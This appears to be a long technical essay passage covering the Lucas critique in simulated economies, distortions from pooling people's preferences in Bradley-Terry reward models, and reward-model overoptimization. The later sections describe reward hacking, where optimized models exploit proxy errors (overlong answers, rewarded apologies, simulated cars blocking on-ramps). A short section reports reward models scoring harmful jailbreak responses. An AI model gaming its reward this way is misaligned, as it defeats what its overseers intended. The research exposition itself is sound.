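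Most of the error seems to come from predicting behaviour badly rather than from judging welfare badly. For the labour tax cut, the fitted model predicts that employment will rise by about 3%, when in truth it rises by 6%. For more transfers, it predicts a fall of about 3%, and the true fall is 5.5%. A rough calculation shows how much this matters. The five predictions are consistent with a household for which 1% more employment is about as bad as 0.4% less consumption. With that exchange rate and the true changes in consumption and employment, the results are

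- labour tax cut: 7.3 − 0.4 × 6.1 = 4.9%;
- more transfers: 3.0 + 0.4 × 5.5 = 5.2%;
- 1960 policy: 1.7 − 0.4 × 9.4 = −2.1%.

More transfers would then come out slightly ahead of the tax cut, and the 1960 policy would count as a loss. If the fitted model had predicted the totals correctly, its welfare judgements would have been about right, although they would still have missed some of the security that transfers give households near the borrowing limit. Jerison's example showed that a model with a representative household can predict behaviour perfectly and still misjudge welfare, but in this economy the predictions of behaviour were the larger problem.

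The 90% intervals were also too narrow. Chang and colleagues made 20 comparisons, covering employment, consumption, output and welfare under each of the five policies, and the true effect almost always lay far outside the interval. The intervals allow for uncertainty about the parameters under the old policy, but not for the chance that the new policy will change them.

Two simplifications make these results unsuitable as advice about real taxes. Households in the model get no benefit from what the government buys, so diverting money from purchases to transfers is bound to look attractive. The welfare figures also compare the economy long before a reform with the economy long after it. The labour tax cut eventually raises the capital stock by 6%, but the figures leave out the consumption people give up to build the extra capital. Both simplifications apply to the predicted effects as well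 as the true ones, so they don't explain the gap between the two columns.

### When the parameters stay put

Not every reform changes the fitted elasticity much. Raising the capital tax from 35% to 47% reduces saving and shrinks the capital stock by 8%, but employment stays at 60%. Roughly the same households work as before, and the fitted elasticity rises only from 2.14 to 2.23, within the margin of error. The fitted model predicts the effects of this reform better than those of the other two that change a single instrument, but it still overstates the welfare loss, predicting about 3.4% when the true loss is 2.6%.

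Chang and colleagues also changed the economy itself to find out which features caused the problem. The next table gives the fitted elasticity under three of the government policies.

| Simulated economy | Benchmark | Labour tax cut | More transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main version | 2.14 | 1.44 | 3.58 |
| Households choose their hours freely | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Full insurance, all-or-nothing work | 1.42 | 1.33 | 1.53 |
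| Main version, with labour measured by its productivity | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.80 |

When households can choose their hours, the problem practically disappears. The fitted elasticity is close to the true 0.4 under every policy, measured technology stays constant, and the preference shocks shrink almost to nothing. These households are still unequal and still can't insure themselves, so inequality alone is not enough to make the fitted preferences depend on taxes.

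That result agrees with a well-known 1998 finding by the economists Per Krusell and Anthony Smith. In principle, a household in such an economy needs to know how much every other household owns to forecast wages and interest rates. Krusell and Smith found that knowing the total capital stock is almost enough. The usual explanation is that most capital belongs to households that save similar fractions of an extra dollar, so Gorman's condition nearly holds among them. But *Solving and estimating heterogenous agent models* (2018) describes an economy in which this near-aggregation breaks down once shocks to investment become volatile enough.

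Chang and colleagues used Krusell and Smith's shortcut to solve their main economy as well. Its households forecast wages and interest rates accurately from total capital alone, yet the elasticity fitted to this economy ranged from 1.22 to 3.58. Total capital summarized the population well enough for forecasting under one tax system, but a model with a single household still couldn't adequately predict the effects of another. Lucas drew the same distinction between forecasting and comparing policies.

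With full insurance and all-or-nothing work, the elasticity varies by only about 15%. In this case the fitted household represents a planner who decides who should work, much as it did in An and colleagues' version of this economy. Most of the remaining variation comes from counting workers without adjusting for their productivity.

The last row of the table is for the main economy again, but with each worker's hours weighted by productivity. The fitted elasticity is much lower and moves by tenths instead of whole points, though it is still almost 50% higher with more transfers than after the labour tax cut. This suggests that much of the original instability came from changes in who was working. An economist who knew each worker's productivity could remove most of it, but that information is hard to get. Chang and colleagues note that the characteristics recorded in surveys explain barely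 40% of the variation in wages.

### How much it matters outside the simulation

In *Are DSGE Approximating Models Invariant to Shifts in Policy?*, Cogley and Yagihashi (2011) argue that a model can still be useful when its parameters shift. (DSGE stands for dynamic stochastic general equilibrium, the family of models that includes the fitted household.) They accept that a model's estimated parameters are strictly invariant only if the model is correct, which no real model is. But a government only needs the parameters to be stable enough for the model to give good advice.

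Cogley and Yagihashi tested this with a central bank that misunderstands how firms set prices. In the true economy, a firm pays a cost whenever it changes a price, so it decides when a change is worthwhile. The bank's model assumes instead that each firm has a fixed probability of getting an opportunity to change its price. When Cogley and Yagihashi changed monetary policy, some of the bank's estimated parameters shifted, but the bank's recommendations still led to good outcomes in the true economy. In a separate paper subtitled *A Credit Channel Experiment*, Yagihashi (2011) studied a central bank whose model misrepresents the role of credit. A change in the inflation target shifted the fitted parameters a lot, but the resulting extra welfare loss was small.

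These results are compatible with those of Chang and colleagues. One possible reason for the difference is the kind of choice involved. A central bank can adjust how strongly it reacts to inflation by small amounts, and near the best setting a small error does very little harm. The government in Chang and colleagues' example chooses between whole packages whose true effects range from a loss of 3.1% to a gain of 5.8%, so an error that reverses the ranking can do a lot of harm. Even there, the fitted model's first choice was good by the standard that Cogley and Yagihashi propose. A large change in a parameter is therefore a reason to check the model's advice, but doesn't by itself show that the advice is bad.

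Newer models with many different households are another reason not to rely too heavily on the exact sizes of the shifts. Every household in Chang and colleagues' economy receives the same transfer, whereas real welfare programmes direct money to the poor. *Heterogeneity, Transfer Progressivity, and Business Cycles* adds targeted transfers to a similar economy, using American data on who takes part in such programmes. Employment and wages then behave quite differently over the business cycle than they do when everyone gets the same transfer. Targeted transfers change which households are on the verge of working, so they would probably change the fitted elasticities as well. The simulated economy also differs from the real one in its elasticity, which was only 0.34 when Chang and colleagues fitted the same representative household to American data, far below any of the values in their main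 simulation.

Some economists doubt that Lucas's problem matters much in real data. In *The Lucas Critique in Practice* (1995), Ericsson and Irons examined every article in a large citation index that cited Lucas's 1976 paper and found virtually no empirical evidence for the critique. They also reported a direct test on the demand for money in the United Kingdom, and counted numerous other studies that they believed refuted the critique for particular relationships.

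They test for a property called super exogeneity. For money, the economist starts with an equation that predicts how much money people hold from variables such as interest rates and income. The economist then looks for times when the behaviour of interest rates or income changed, for example because the central bank adopted a new rule. If the Lucas critique applies to this relationship, the money equation should change at those times too, so finding that it stayed the same is evidence against the critique in this case.

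In *Testing for the Lucas Critique*, Lindé (2001) applied the test to data from a simulated economy in which he could verify that the critique was quantitatively important. In samples of realistic length, the test failed to detect the problem. A long list of equations that pass the test is therefore much weaker evidence than it looks. Lubik and Surico (2006) confirmed the difficulty with small samples and identified another. Standard stability tests assume that random shocks are equally large before and after a policy change, so they can miss a real change in the equation when the size of the shocks changes too.

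Lindé's result weakens the evidence against the critique but isn't evidence for it. In *How Structural Are Structural Parameters?*, Fernandez-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramirez looked for such evidence in American data by letting a model's supposedly deep parameters drift over time. They found strong signs of drift, including in the parameters that describe how firms set prices. As Chang and colleagues summarize the result, prices appear to be easier to change when inflation is high, which suggests that the pricing parameter depends on monetary policy. But this need not be an effect of averaging over different firms. A firm that can choose when to change its prices has good reason to do so more often when inflation is high, so a model that treats the frequency as fixed will show a drifting parameter even if all firms are alike.

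## What a reward model trained on many people's choices measures

A pooled reward model can have the same problem as Chang and colleagues' fitted household. Its scores are pseudo-true values that describe one imaginary judge fitted to many people's choices. They can change with the mix of people who make the comparisons and the mix of responses they compare.

### Who compares

Suppose that experts and beginners choose between a technical answer, A, and a plain one, B. Each group follows the Bradley-Terry model with scores of its own. For experts, A scores 1 point higher than B, so they choose it 73% of the time. For beginners, A scores 3 points lower, so they choose it 5% of the time. If experts make 70% of the comparisons, A wins

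0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.047 = 0.526

of them, and the pooled reward model gives A a lead of ln(0.526/0.474) = 0.10. If the experts' share falls to 60%, A wins only 0.458 of the comparisons and trails by 0.17. The lead changes hands when experts make up 66%.

The table shows whether the pooled score is an average of what the two groups want, by comparing the pooled gap between A and B with the average of the experts' gap (+1) and the beginners' gap (−3).

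| Experts' share | A's win rate | Pooled score gap | Average of individual gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.458 | −0.17 | −0.6 |
| 70% | 0.526 | +0.10 | −0.2 |
| 80% | 0.594 | +0.38 | +0.2 |

The average changes sign at 75%, so when experts make up between 66% and 75% of the judges, the pooled score favours A and the average favours B. The two measures differ because a choice rate can't fall below zero. Beginners already rarely choose A with a gap of −3, so a gap of −10 would lower their choice rate only slightly. At an expert share of 70%, that change would lower the pooled gap only from 0.10 to 0.05, but it would lower the average from −0.2 to −2.3.

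In a more practical example from *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) describe a company that trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' choices. Most of the customers come from well-off families and slightly prefer to read about something other than Pell Grants, an American aid programme for low-income students. The poorer customers badly need that information, but each of their choices counts the same as anyone else's, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

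The average is not obviously the right standard either. The gap of −3 measures how consistently beginners choose B, and people can choose very consistently between two things they hardly care about. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) nevertheless defend averaging in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*. Comparisons determine only the differences between a person's scores, so many sets of individual scores fit the same choices. Under mild conditions, weighted averages are the only way to combine people's scores that gives the same ranking of responses for every such set. Shirali and colleagues prefer to weight everyone equally but regard the choice of weights as a social question that mathematics can't settle.

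With only two responses, the pooled gap reproduces the observed win rate exactly, so a developer who checked the fit would find no error and no sign that the data came from two groups who disagree.

### What is compared

With three responses, a pooled score can change even when the same people keep judging the same way. Suppose that 60% of people rank the responses A, B, C from best to worst, 40% rank them B, C, A, and everyone always chooses the response they rank higher. Then A wins 60% of its comparisons with B and 60% with C, and B always beats C.

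To find the scores, write p(i, j) for the share of comparisons between i and j that i wins, and w(i, j) for the share of all comparisons that pair i with j. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model means choosing the scores r that maximize

Σ w(i, j) [p(i, j) log σ(r(i) − r(j)) + p(j, i) log σ(r(j) − r(i))],

where the sum runs over all pairs and σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)). Setting the derivative with respect to r(i) to zero gives, for every response i,

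Σ w(i, j) p(i, j) = Σ w(i, j) σ(r(i) − r(j)),

where both sums run over the opponents j. The left side is the number of wins that response i actually had, as a share of all comparisons, and the right side is the number that the scores predict. The fit therefore gets each response's total right, but it can get individual pairs wrong.

If every pair is equally common, A has 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 wins out of a possible 2, B has 0.4 + 1 = 1.4 and C has 0.4. The scores that reproduce these totals are 0 for A, 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C. The reward model therefore ranks B first and predicts that A will beat B only 42% of the time, although A beats B 60% of the time.

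Suppose the language model stops producing C. Only comparisons between A and B remain, A wins 60% of them, and a newly fitted reward model scores A 0.41 higher than B. If each comparison draws two responses independently, and A and B are equally common, A overtakes B as soon as C makes up less than a fifth of the responses. Since C has the lowest score, a language model trained on the original scores would tend to produce less of it, which could be enough to cause the reversal.

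The frequencies w matter only because the Bradley-Terry model is wrong here. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, proved that the fit minimizes the average KL divergence between the true choice rates and the fitted ones, weighted by how often each pair occurs. Scores that match every choice rate exactly are best whatever the frequencies, but if no such scores exist, the frequencies determine how the errors are distributed across pairs. Disagreement between people is enough to rule out an exact match, because a mixture of people who each follow the Bradley-Terry model doesn't in general follow it as a group, as Shirali and colleagues show.

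### The voting rule inside the fit

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a judgement but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the judge's identity, the instructions the judge received, or a passing mood. They proved that when hidden context affects people's pooled preferences, a reward model fitted to those preferences ranks responses by their Borda count, the average chance that people prefer a response to the alternatives. In the example, the averages over the two rivals are 0.7 for B, 0.6 for A and 0.2 for C, in the same order as the fitted scores.

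The theorem assumes a finite set of responses, unlimited data and comparisons that pair the responses uniformly at random. It also assumes that the scores can take any values, whereas a real reward model can produce only the scores that its neural network can represent. A small penalty on large scores ensures exactly one best fit.

When all pairs are equally common, the condition on wins means that a response's total of predicted wins must equal its total of actual wins, which determines its Borda count. (Adding half a win for an imagined comparison of each response with itself makes the totals cover the same opponents.) Because the curve σ always rises, a response with a higher score has more predicted wins against every opponent, and therefore more actual wins in total. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) points out that this step needs a strictly rising curve.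 If the curve had flat stretches, two responses could have different scores and the same number of predicted wins.

The result concerns only the order of the scores. The size of the gaps between them also matters in training, because the usual objective includes a KL penalty. Only the order would matter if a developer just searched for the highest-scoring response.

A Borda count uses the number of alternatives a person ranks between two responses in place of how strongly that person prefers one to the other. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a response's Borda count equals its average percentile in people's own rankings. In the three-response example, the minority ranks C between B and A, so including C widens B's lead over A in their rankings by one place. The majority ranks nothing between A and B. Adding or removing C therefore changes how much the minority's dislike of A counts.

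A pooled reward model can rank a different response first even when majorities and averages agree. Suppose that 60% of people value A at 10, B at 1 and C at 0, and the other 40% value B at 2, C at 1 and A at 0. The average values are 6 for A, 1.4 for B and 0.4 for C, and in every pair most people choose the response with the higher average. The pooled reward model still puts B first. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that such cases exist, but they also found that the pooled scores generally put responses in the same order as the average does if people's departures from the average are independent between responses and have the same random distribution for each one. That is a reasonable description of judges who are merely careless, but not of experts and beginners, who disagree systematically about particular kinds of answer.

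Shirali and colleagues extended the theorem to responses that are not equally common. They studied direct preference optimization, which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model, and they note that similar conclusions hold for RLHF. Training ranks each response by the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a response drawn at random from the dataset, so comparisons with common responses count more than comparisons with rare ones. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) defines the same measure, a weighted Borda count, and shows that estimates converge to it as more users contribute. Collecting more data of the same kind therefore makes the estimate more precise, but the result still depends on the mix of responses.

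In one of Shirali and colleagues' examples, two equally large groups judge three responses. One group scores them 6, 1 and 4, and the other scores them 3, 9 and 4. The second response has the highest average score, 5. When the first two responses are equally common, training ranks the second above the first if the third makes up 2% of the data, but below the first if the third makes up 4%. This small change reverses the order only because the first two responses are almost tied, with the second winning 50.2% of the comparisons between them.

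### What anonymous comparisons can't reveal

A better fitting procedure can't solve this problem in general, because the data may not contain the necessary information. In the earlier population, 70% are experts with a gap of +1 and 30% are beginners with a gap of −3, and A wins 52.6% of its comparisons with B. A would also win 52.6% of the time in a population where everyone had the same gap of +0.10. The anonymous records from the two populations are statistically identical, yet the average gap is −0.2 in the first and +0.10 in the second. Any procedure that takes only these records as input must rank A and B the same way for both populations, so it must be wrong about one of them.

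Siththaranjan and colleagues proved a general version of this impossibility for people who always choose the option they prefer, and Shirali and colleagues extended it to every model in which choice probabilities vary continuously with the scores. The impossibility holds even with unlimited data. Developers can avoid it only if they know something about who made each choice, which lets them train models that produce separate scores for each user.

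The review *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a result by Qin and colleagues that comparisons of two responses can't reveal how preferences are distributed across hidden types of judge, and that doing so takes rankings of at least three. Ouyang and colleagues had such rankings for InstructGPT, but they fitted a single score to pairs, which doesn't use the extra information about types of judge.

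### Two sets of instructions in one dataset

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect of hidden context on a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic. In half of the comparisons, judges chose the more helpful and honest of two responses. In the other half, they chose the less harmful one. The researchers trained one reward model on each half and a third on the whole dataset, with no labels showing which criterion applied to each comparison.

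They then tested the reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. For each prompt, each reward model scored a safe response and a harmful one. The table shows how often the harmful response scored higher. It also shows how often each reward model agreed with human judges about which of two responses to an ordinary request was more helpful.

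| Training data | Harmful response scores higher | Agreement on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness comparisons | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The reward model trained on harmlessness comparisons almost always preferred the safe response, but it was no better than chance at judging helpfulness. The model trained on both kinds of comparison recovered most of the accuracy on helpfulness but preferred the safe response much less often. A harmful answer to a jailbreak is often more "helpful" than a refusal, and combining the comparisons lets a large advantage on one criterion outweigh a disadvantage on the other. In this case, the proportion of each kind of comparison affects how strongly the model favors safe responses, whether or not the developer intends it to.

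Siththaranjan and colleagues tried only an even mix of the two halves, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly the failure rate changes as one half's share grows. They also tested reward models, not chatbots trained on them. And because jailbreaks are unusual prompts, part of the 25.1% may come from poor generalization rather than from the mixture.

A further measurement suggests that the mixture itself is detectable. The researchers trained versions of the reward model that give each response a range of possible scores instead of a single number. They calculated what share of the variation in scores comes from differences between responses rather than from uncertainty about how good each response is. In one version, the share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and only 0.53 for the two combined. Researchers can therefore find signs in anonymous data that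 judges are applying different standards, even though they can't work out the average of those standards from the data.

### How often the mix of options changes the ranking

The examples with three responses show that the ranking can depend on what people compare, but not how often this happens. To find out, Shirali and colleagues examined 1,519 questions from 19 surveys by the Pew Research Center. They treated each question's possible answers as the options, estimated how strongly different groups favoured each one, and calculated the weighted Borda counts that pairwise comparisons would produce. In 306 questions, or 20%, some change in how often the options appear would alter their ranking, and in 136 it would alter the winner.

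One question put to 5,101 people was how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. Republicans made up 45% of the sample, Democrats 48% and others 7%. When the four answers appear equally often, the pooled ranking puts a lukewarm answer first, although each group ranks it second or third. Averaging the groups' estimated scores instead puts "not at all likely" first. Shifting a fifth of the appearances from some answers to others is enough to change the pooled winner.

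For four-fifths of the questions, no change in the frequencies would have altered the order. For half of the rest, the order held until more than about 23% of the appearances had shifted. Survey answers are also quite unlike chatbot responses, and Shirali and colleagues calculated the pairwise choices from a model of choice instead of observing them.

They also trained a language model on realistic conversations judged by three artificial groups, which preferred long, short and medium-length text. A pooled reward model ranked 89.6% of test pairs in the same order as the groups' average score. Training only on labels that all three groups agreed on, which is one way to recover the average, raised this to 93.9%. Pooling therefore distorted some rankings but preserved most of them, even though the groups were constructed to disagree.

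Votes on the public website LMArena provide more direct evidence. Visitors type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for one, and the site ranks the models with a Bradley-Terry fit. The fit scores whole models rather than single responses, but the mathematics is the same. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, analysed more than 100,000 of these votes on 55 models. They removed one family of models at a time and checked whether the remaining models changed order. Removing the family with the most influence on a given model moved that model by one to four places. Removing an equal number of votes at random could account for only some of this movement.

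Changing the mix of prompts had larger effects. Fleisig and colleagues added up to 10,000 copies of real votes in whichever language most favoured a chosen model. Reka Core rose from 33rd place to 18th with extra prompts in Hungarian, and a small Llama model rose from 38th to 23rd with extra prompts in Croatian. These are worst cases, because the researchers picked the most favourable language for each model and ranks change easily where many models have nearly equal scores. The main LMArena ranking also uses over 5 million votes, so moving it would take many more extra prompts.

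Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) also analysed LMArena votes in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, grouping them by the language of the prompt. For each pair of models, they calculated how often two language groups, drawn at random in proportion to their votes, would disagree about which model was better. The figure was between 42% and 47% for the five most disputed pairs. For example, Claude Opus 4 Thinking was stronger overall than Gemini 2.0 Flash, but voters who wrote in languages other than English tended to prefer Gemini. The winner of such a pair depends on how many votes come from each language. The groups disagreed less about most other pairs, so the pooled results for those pairs are less sensitive to each language's share of the votes.

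### Which raters choose which model

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) tested how the choice of raters affects everyone else. Its 1,500 participants, from 75 countries, held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. They wrote their own prompts, often on controversial subjects because the instructions encouraged it, and rated up to four models' opening replies from 1 to 100.

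The researchers then used the American and British participants to simulate panels that each pick one model for everybody. They drew each panel at random, found the model it rated highest on average, and measured how well that model suited a wider population. Some panels had 10, 20, 50 or 100 members drawn from a representative sample. Others had 100 members who were all men, all white or all aged 45 and over.

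Smaller panels more often picked a model that suited the population badly. In the American sample, panels of men did worse for the whole population than same-sized panels drawn from everyone. Panels of white participants appeared to do slightly better than representative panels for the whole population, but worse for people who were not white.

No choice of panel could have satisfied most people. Even the most popular model in the American sample had only a 45% chance of writing the reply a participant liked best of the four they saw, compared with the 25% expected from picking at random.

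Kirk and colleagues' experiment shows that who the raters are can change which model wins and who benefits from it. It doesn't test a Bradley-Terry reward model or training, because the panels chose between finished models by average rating. The rankings also differed greatly by region. For example, Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among participants from Africa than overall, and Llama 7B ranked seven places lower among those from Asia. But even random groups of 100 people disagreed a lot about which of the ten leading models was best, so some of these regional differences are probably noise.

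Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) measured this more clearly in a newer and much larger study, *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*. They collected comparisons of 28 models from 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom, then estimated an overall score for each model along with adjustments for the rater's age, ethnicity and politics. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups.

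Age affected the top of the ranking as well. Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34, but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the United Kingdom it came second among the young and tenth among the old. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first overall and in the older groups, with a 95.6% overall probability of being the best model. A developer who asked only young Americans would have picked Magistral Medium instead. Further down the ranking, many models had such similar scores that a difference of two or three places could reflect a very small difference in preference.

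In these studies and on LMArena, people wrote their own prompts, so groups of raters may differ partly because they asked different things. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, give the example of medical experts and laypeople. Experts ask more specialized questions, which lead to answers full of jargon, and they also like such answers better. A reward model fitted to their votes may score jargon highly for everyone, even though it is good only for experts.

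Kirk and colleagues found some signs that raters' preferences matter apart from the topics they choose. Older participants talked more about elections and travel, and Americans asked about abortion more than people from other regions did. But most clusters of similar prompts came from a varied mix of people, and participants who asked nearly the same question, such as whether God exists, still disagreed about the answers.

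When groups ask different questions, reweighting the old comparisons may not be enough to predict the effect of a change in composition. If laypeople start asking the specialized questions that only experts used to ask, reweighting can't supply laypeople's judgements of the answers, because the old data contain none.

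## What happens when a model is optimized against a fixed reward model

Training against a reward model can give disappointing results because the people involved have changed or because the reward model has errors. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) isolated the effect of such errors by replacing the people with a program.

### A judge that never changes

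The program was the 6-billion-parameter reward model that Ouyang and colleagues had built for InstructGPT. Gao and colleagues called it the gold model and treated its scores as the truth. They had a language model write pairs of responses to InstructGPT prompts and labeled the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They then trained smaller reward models, called proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 90,000 of these labels. They optimized a language model against a proxy and used the gold model to check whether the responses had improved.

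They optimized in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n responses and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. The language model doesn't change, but the selected responses follow a different distribution, whose KL divergence from the original is log n − (n − 1)/n. Reinforcement learning instead adjusts the language model's probabilities step by step. For most of these runs, the researchers switched off the KL penalty.

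This design has one judge, one set of prompts and no users who come or go. The gold model gives every response a single number, so its preferences never conflict, and its Borda counts rank any two responses in the same order whatever other responses are included. So changing the mix of judges or options cannot change what a perfect proxy would learn. Ouyang and colleagues trained the gold model on many contractors' choices, but any distortion from pooling them is a fixed part of the gold score. If the gold score falls, the search must have reached responses that the proxy overrates.

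For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 responses according to a small proxy was a sponge, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a muddled answer about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a pothole, whose gold score of 0.55 was slightly higher than the sponge's. Scores for single questions are noisy, and a clear trend appears only in averages over many prompts. The pothole's score also shows that the gold score is an imperfect measure of answer quality.

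### The rise and fall of the gold score

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, and let R be the average gold score relative to the starting model, in standard deviations. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit their results:

- best-of-n sampling: R = d(a − b d);
- reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b log d).

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. A larger a means a faster initial gain, and a larger b means that the gain runs out sooner. The researchers chose the formulas because they fit the data, not because a theory predicted them. However, they chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only for n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for n up to 60,000 well. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

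The peak comes where the slope is zero. For best-of-n sampling the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at d = a/(2b) and its height is a²/(4b). For reinforcement learning the slope is a − b log d − b, so the peak is at log d = a/b − 1 and its height is bd.

For example, if a = 1 and b = 0.25 in best-of-n sampling, the peak is at d = 2. This is a KL divergence of 4, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 147 responses.

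| Responses to choose from (n) | KL divergence | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |

Most of the gain comes from the first ten responses, and the decline is slow because the KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. Reinforcement learning can reach much larger KL divergences. With a = 0.5 and b = 0.2, the gold score peaks at 0.90 when the KL divergence is 20 and drops to 0.39 when it is 100.

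In the experiments, reinforcement learning also reached the same improvement, and the same degree of overoptimization, at a much higher KL divergence than best-of-n sampling. Gao and colleagues therefore warn against using KL divergence to compare different methods. The two methods look more alike when one plots the gold score against the proxy score, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak gold score.

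### What moves the peak

Larger proxies were harder to exploit. As their size increased, b fell smoothly, while a stayed almost the same for reinforcement learning. In the reinforcement learning example, even a small drop in b, from 0.20 to 0.18, moves the peak from a KL divergence of 20 to 35 and raises its height from 0.90 to about 1.07.

More comparisons also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Going through the same 2,000 comparisons four times made no difference to the gold score, whereas using 8,000 different comparisons improved it substantially. Retraining the reward model on new responses helps too, though *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that the improvement began to level off after three rounds.

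Gao and colleagues tested language models of only two sizes, and size had little effect on overoptimization. The model with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score than the one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimization. But both reached their peak gold score at almost the same KL divergence, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores.

Adding a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. At any given distance from the starting model, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score. The researchers caution that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

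### Why noise alone can't explain the fall

The simplest faulty proxy is the gold score plus random noise. If the gold score and the noise are independent and normally distributed, a response with proxy score s has an expected gold score of

mean gold score + (s − mean proxy score) × V/(V + N),

where V is the variance of the gold score and N the variance of the noise. When the two variances are equal, each extra point of proxy score brings half a point of gold score. Half of the apparent improvement is luck, but the responses keep getting better. Gao and colleagues concluded that noise of this kind could not by itself explain their falling curves.

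A constant bias can't explain them either. As *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out, a proxy that gives every response the same undeserved bonus still ranks the responses correctly.

The errors may be related to quality. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) studies normally distributed errors that have a covariance c with the gold score. The factor V/(V + N) then becomes (V + c)/(V + N + 2c), which may be positive or negative but is the same at every proxy score, so the expected gold score either always rises or always falls. For it to rise and then fall, the relation between proxy and gold must be different among the highest-scoring responses.

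Gao and colleagues think this is mainly what happened in their experiments. Suppose longer answers are better throughout the training comparisons. The proxy learns to reward length, and optimization then produces answers much longer than any in the comparisons, past the point where more text helps. In other experiments with InstructGPT prompts, the researchers had seen optimized models write very long answers when short ones would have been better. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies.

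Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, based a definition of reward hacking on this change. They count a score as a proxy only if it has a positive correlation with the true reward across the behaviour of a starting model:

E[((proxy − mean proxy)/σ(proxy)) × ((true − mean true)/σ(true))] = r > 0.

Here E is the average over what the starting model does, and σ is a standard deviation. Reward hacking occurs when a model optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the starting model.

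In one traffic simulation, a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. Average speed is a good proxy for short journey times as long as the cars drive much as people do. But a model optimized for average speed makes its cars block the motorway on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway speeds up while the drivers behind the blockage wait indefinitely. Human drivers almost never do this, so the failure could not be predicted from the correlation in ordinary traffic.

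Laidlaw and colleagues also trained a language model in a set-up like that of Gao and colleagues, with a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. The starting model had a true reward of 16.37, and optimization without any penalty reduced it to 9.16. Overoptimization doesn't always leave a model worse than it started. In the best-of-n example, choosing from 60,000 responses is worse than choosing from 147 but still better than taking the first response, so it wouldn't count as reward hacking under this definition.

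The true reward doesn't always rise and then fall as a proxy is optimized. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) ran optimization experiments on many pairs of randomly generated true and proxy rewards in small artificial environments. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this pattern as inevitable for a broad class of selection methods that includes best-of-n sampling. But *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* explains that the analysis behind this claim also allows for steady improvement, immediate decline, or a decline followed by improvement, depending on the conditions.

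### Rare but enormous errors

A proxy's errors may be small most of the time but occasionally huge. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, showed that heavy-tailed errors let a model earn an extremely high proxy reward while staying very close to its starting point.

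Suppose the chance of an error larger than t is 1/t². Errors above 10,000 occur in one of every 100 million responses. A model that produces them in one of every 1,000 responses, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average proxy reward by at least 10. Its KL divergence from the starting model is only about 0.01. With a light tail, where the chance of an error larger than t is e^(−t), the same change would require a KL divergence of about 10.

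In the heavy-tailed case, a KL penalty hardly discourages the change. Users get the same answers as before 99.9% of the time, so average quality may not improve at all, however high the proxy reward climbs. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. They also proved that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty makes quality rise without limit.

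Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that independence is a strong assumption. Majka and El-Mhamdi constructed a case where it fails because heavy-tailed errors tend to be largest for the worst responses. In their case, selecting for a high proxy score drives the true score to its minimum.

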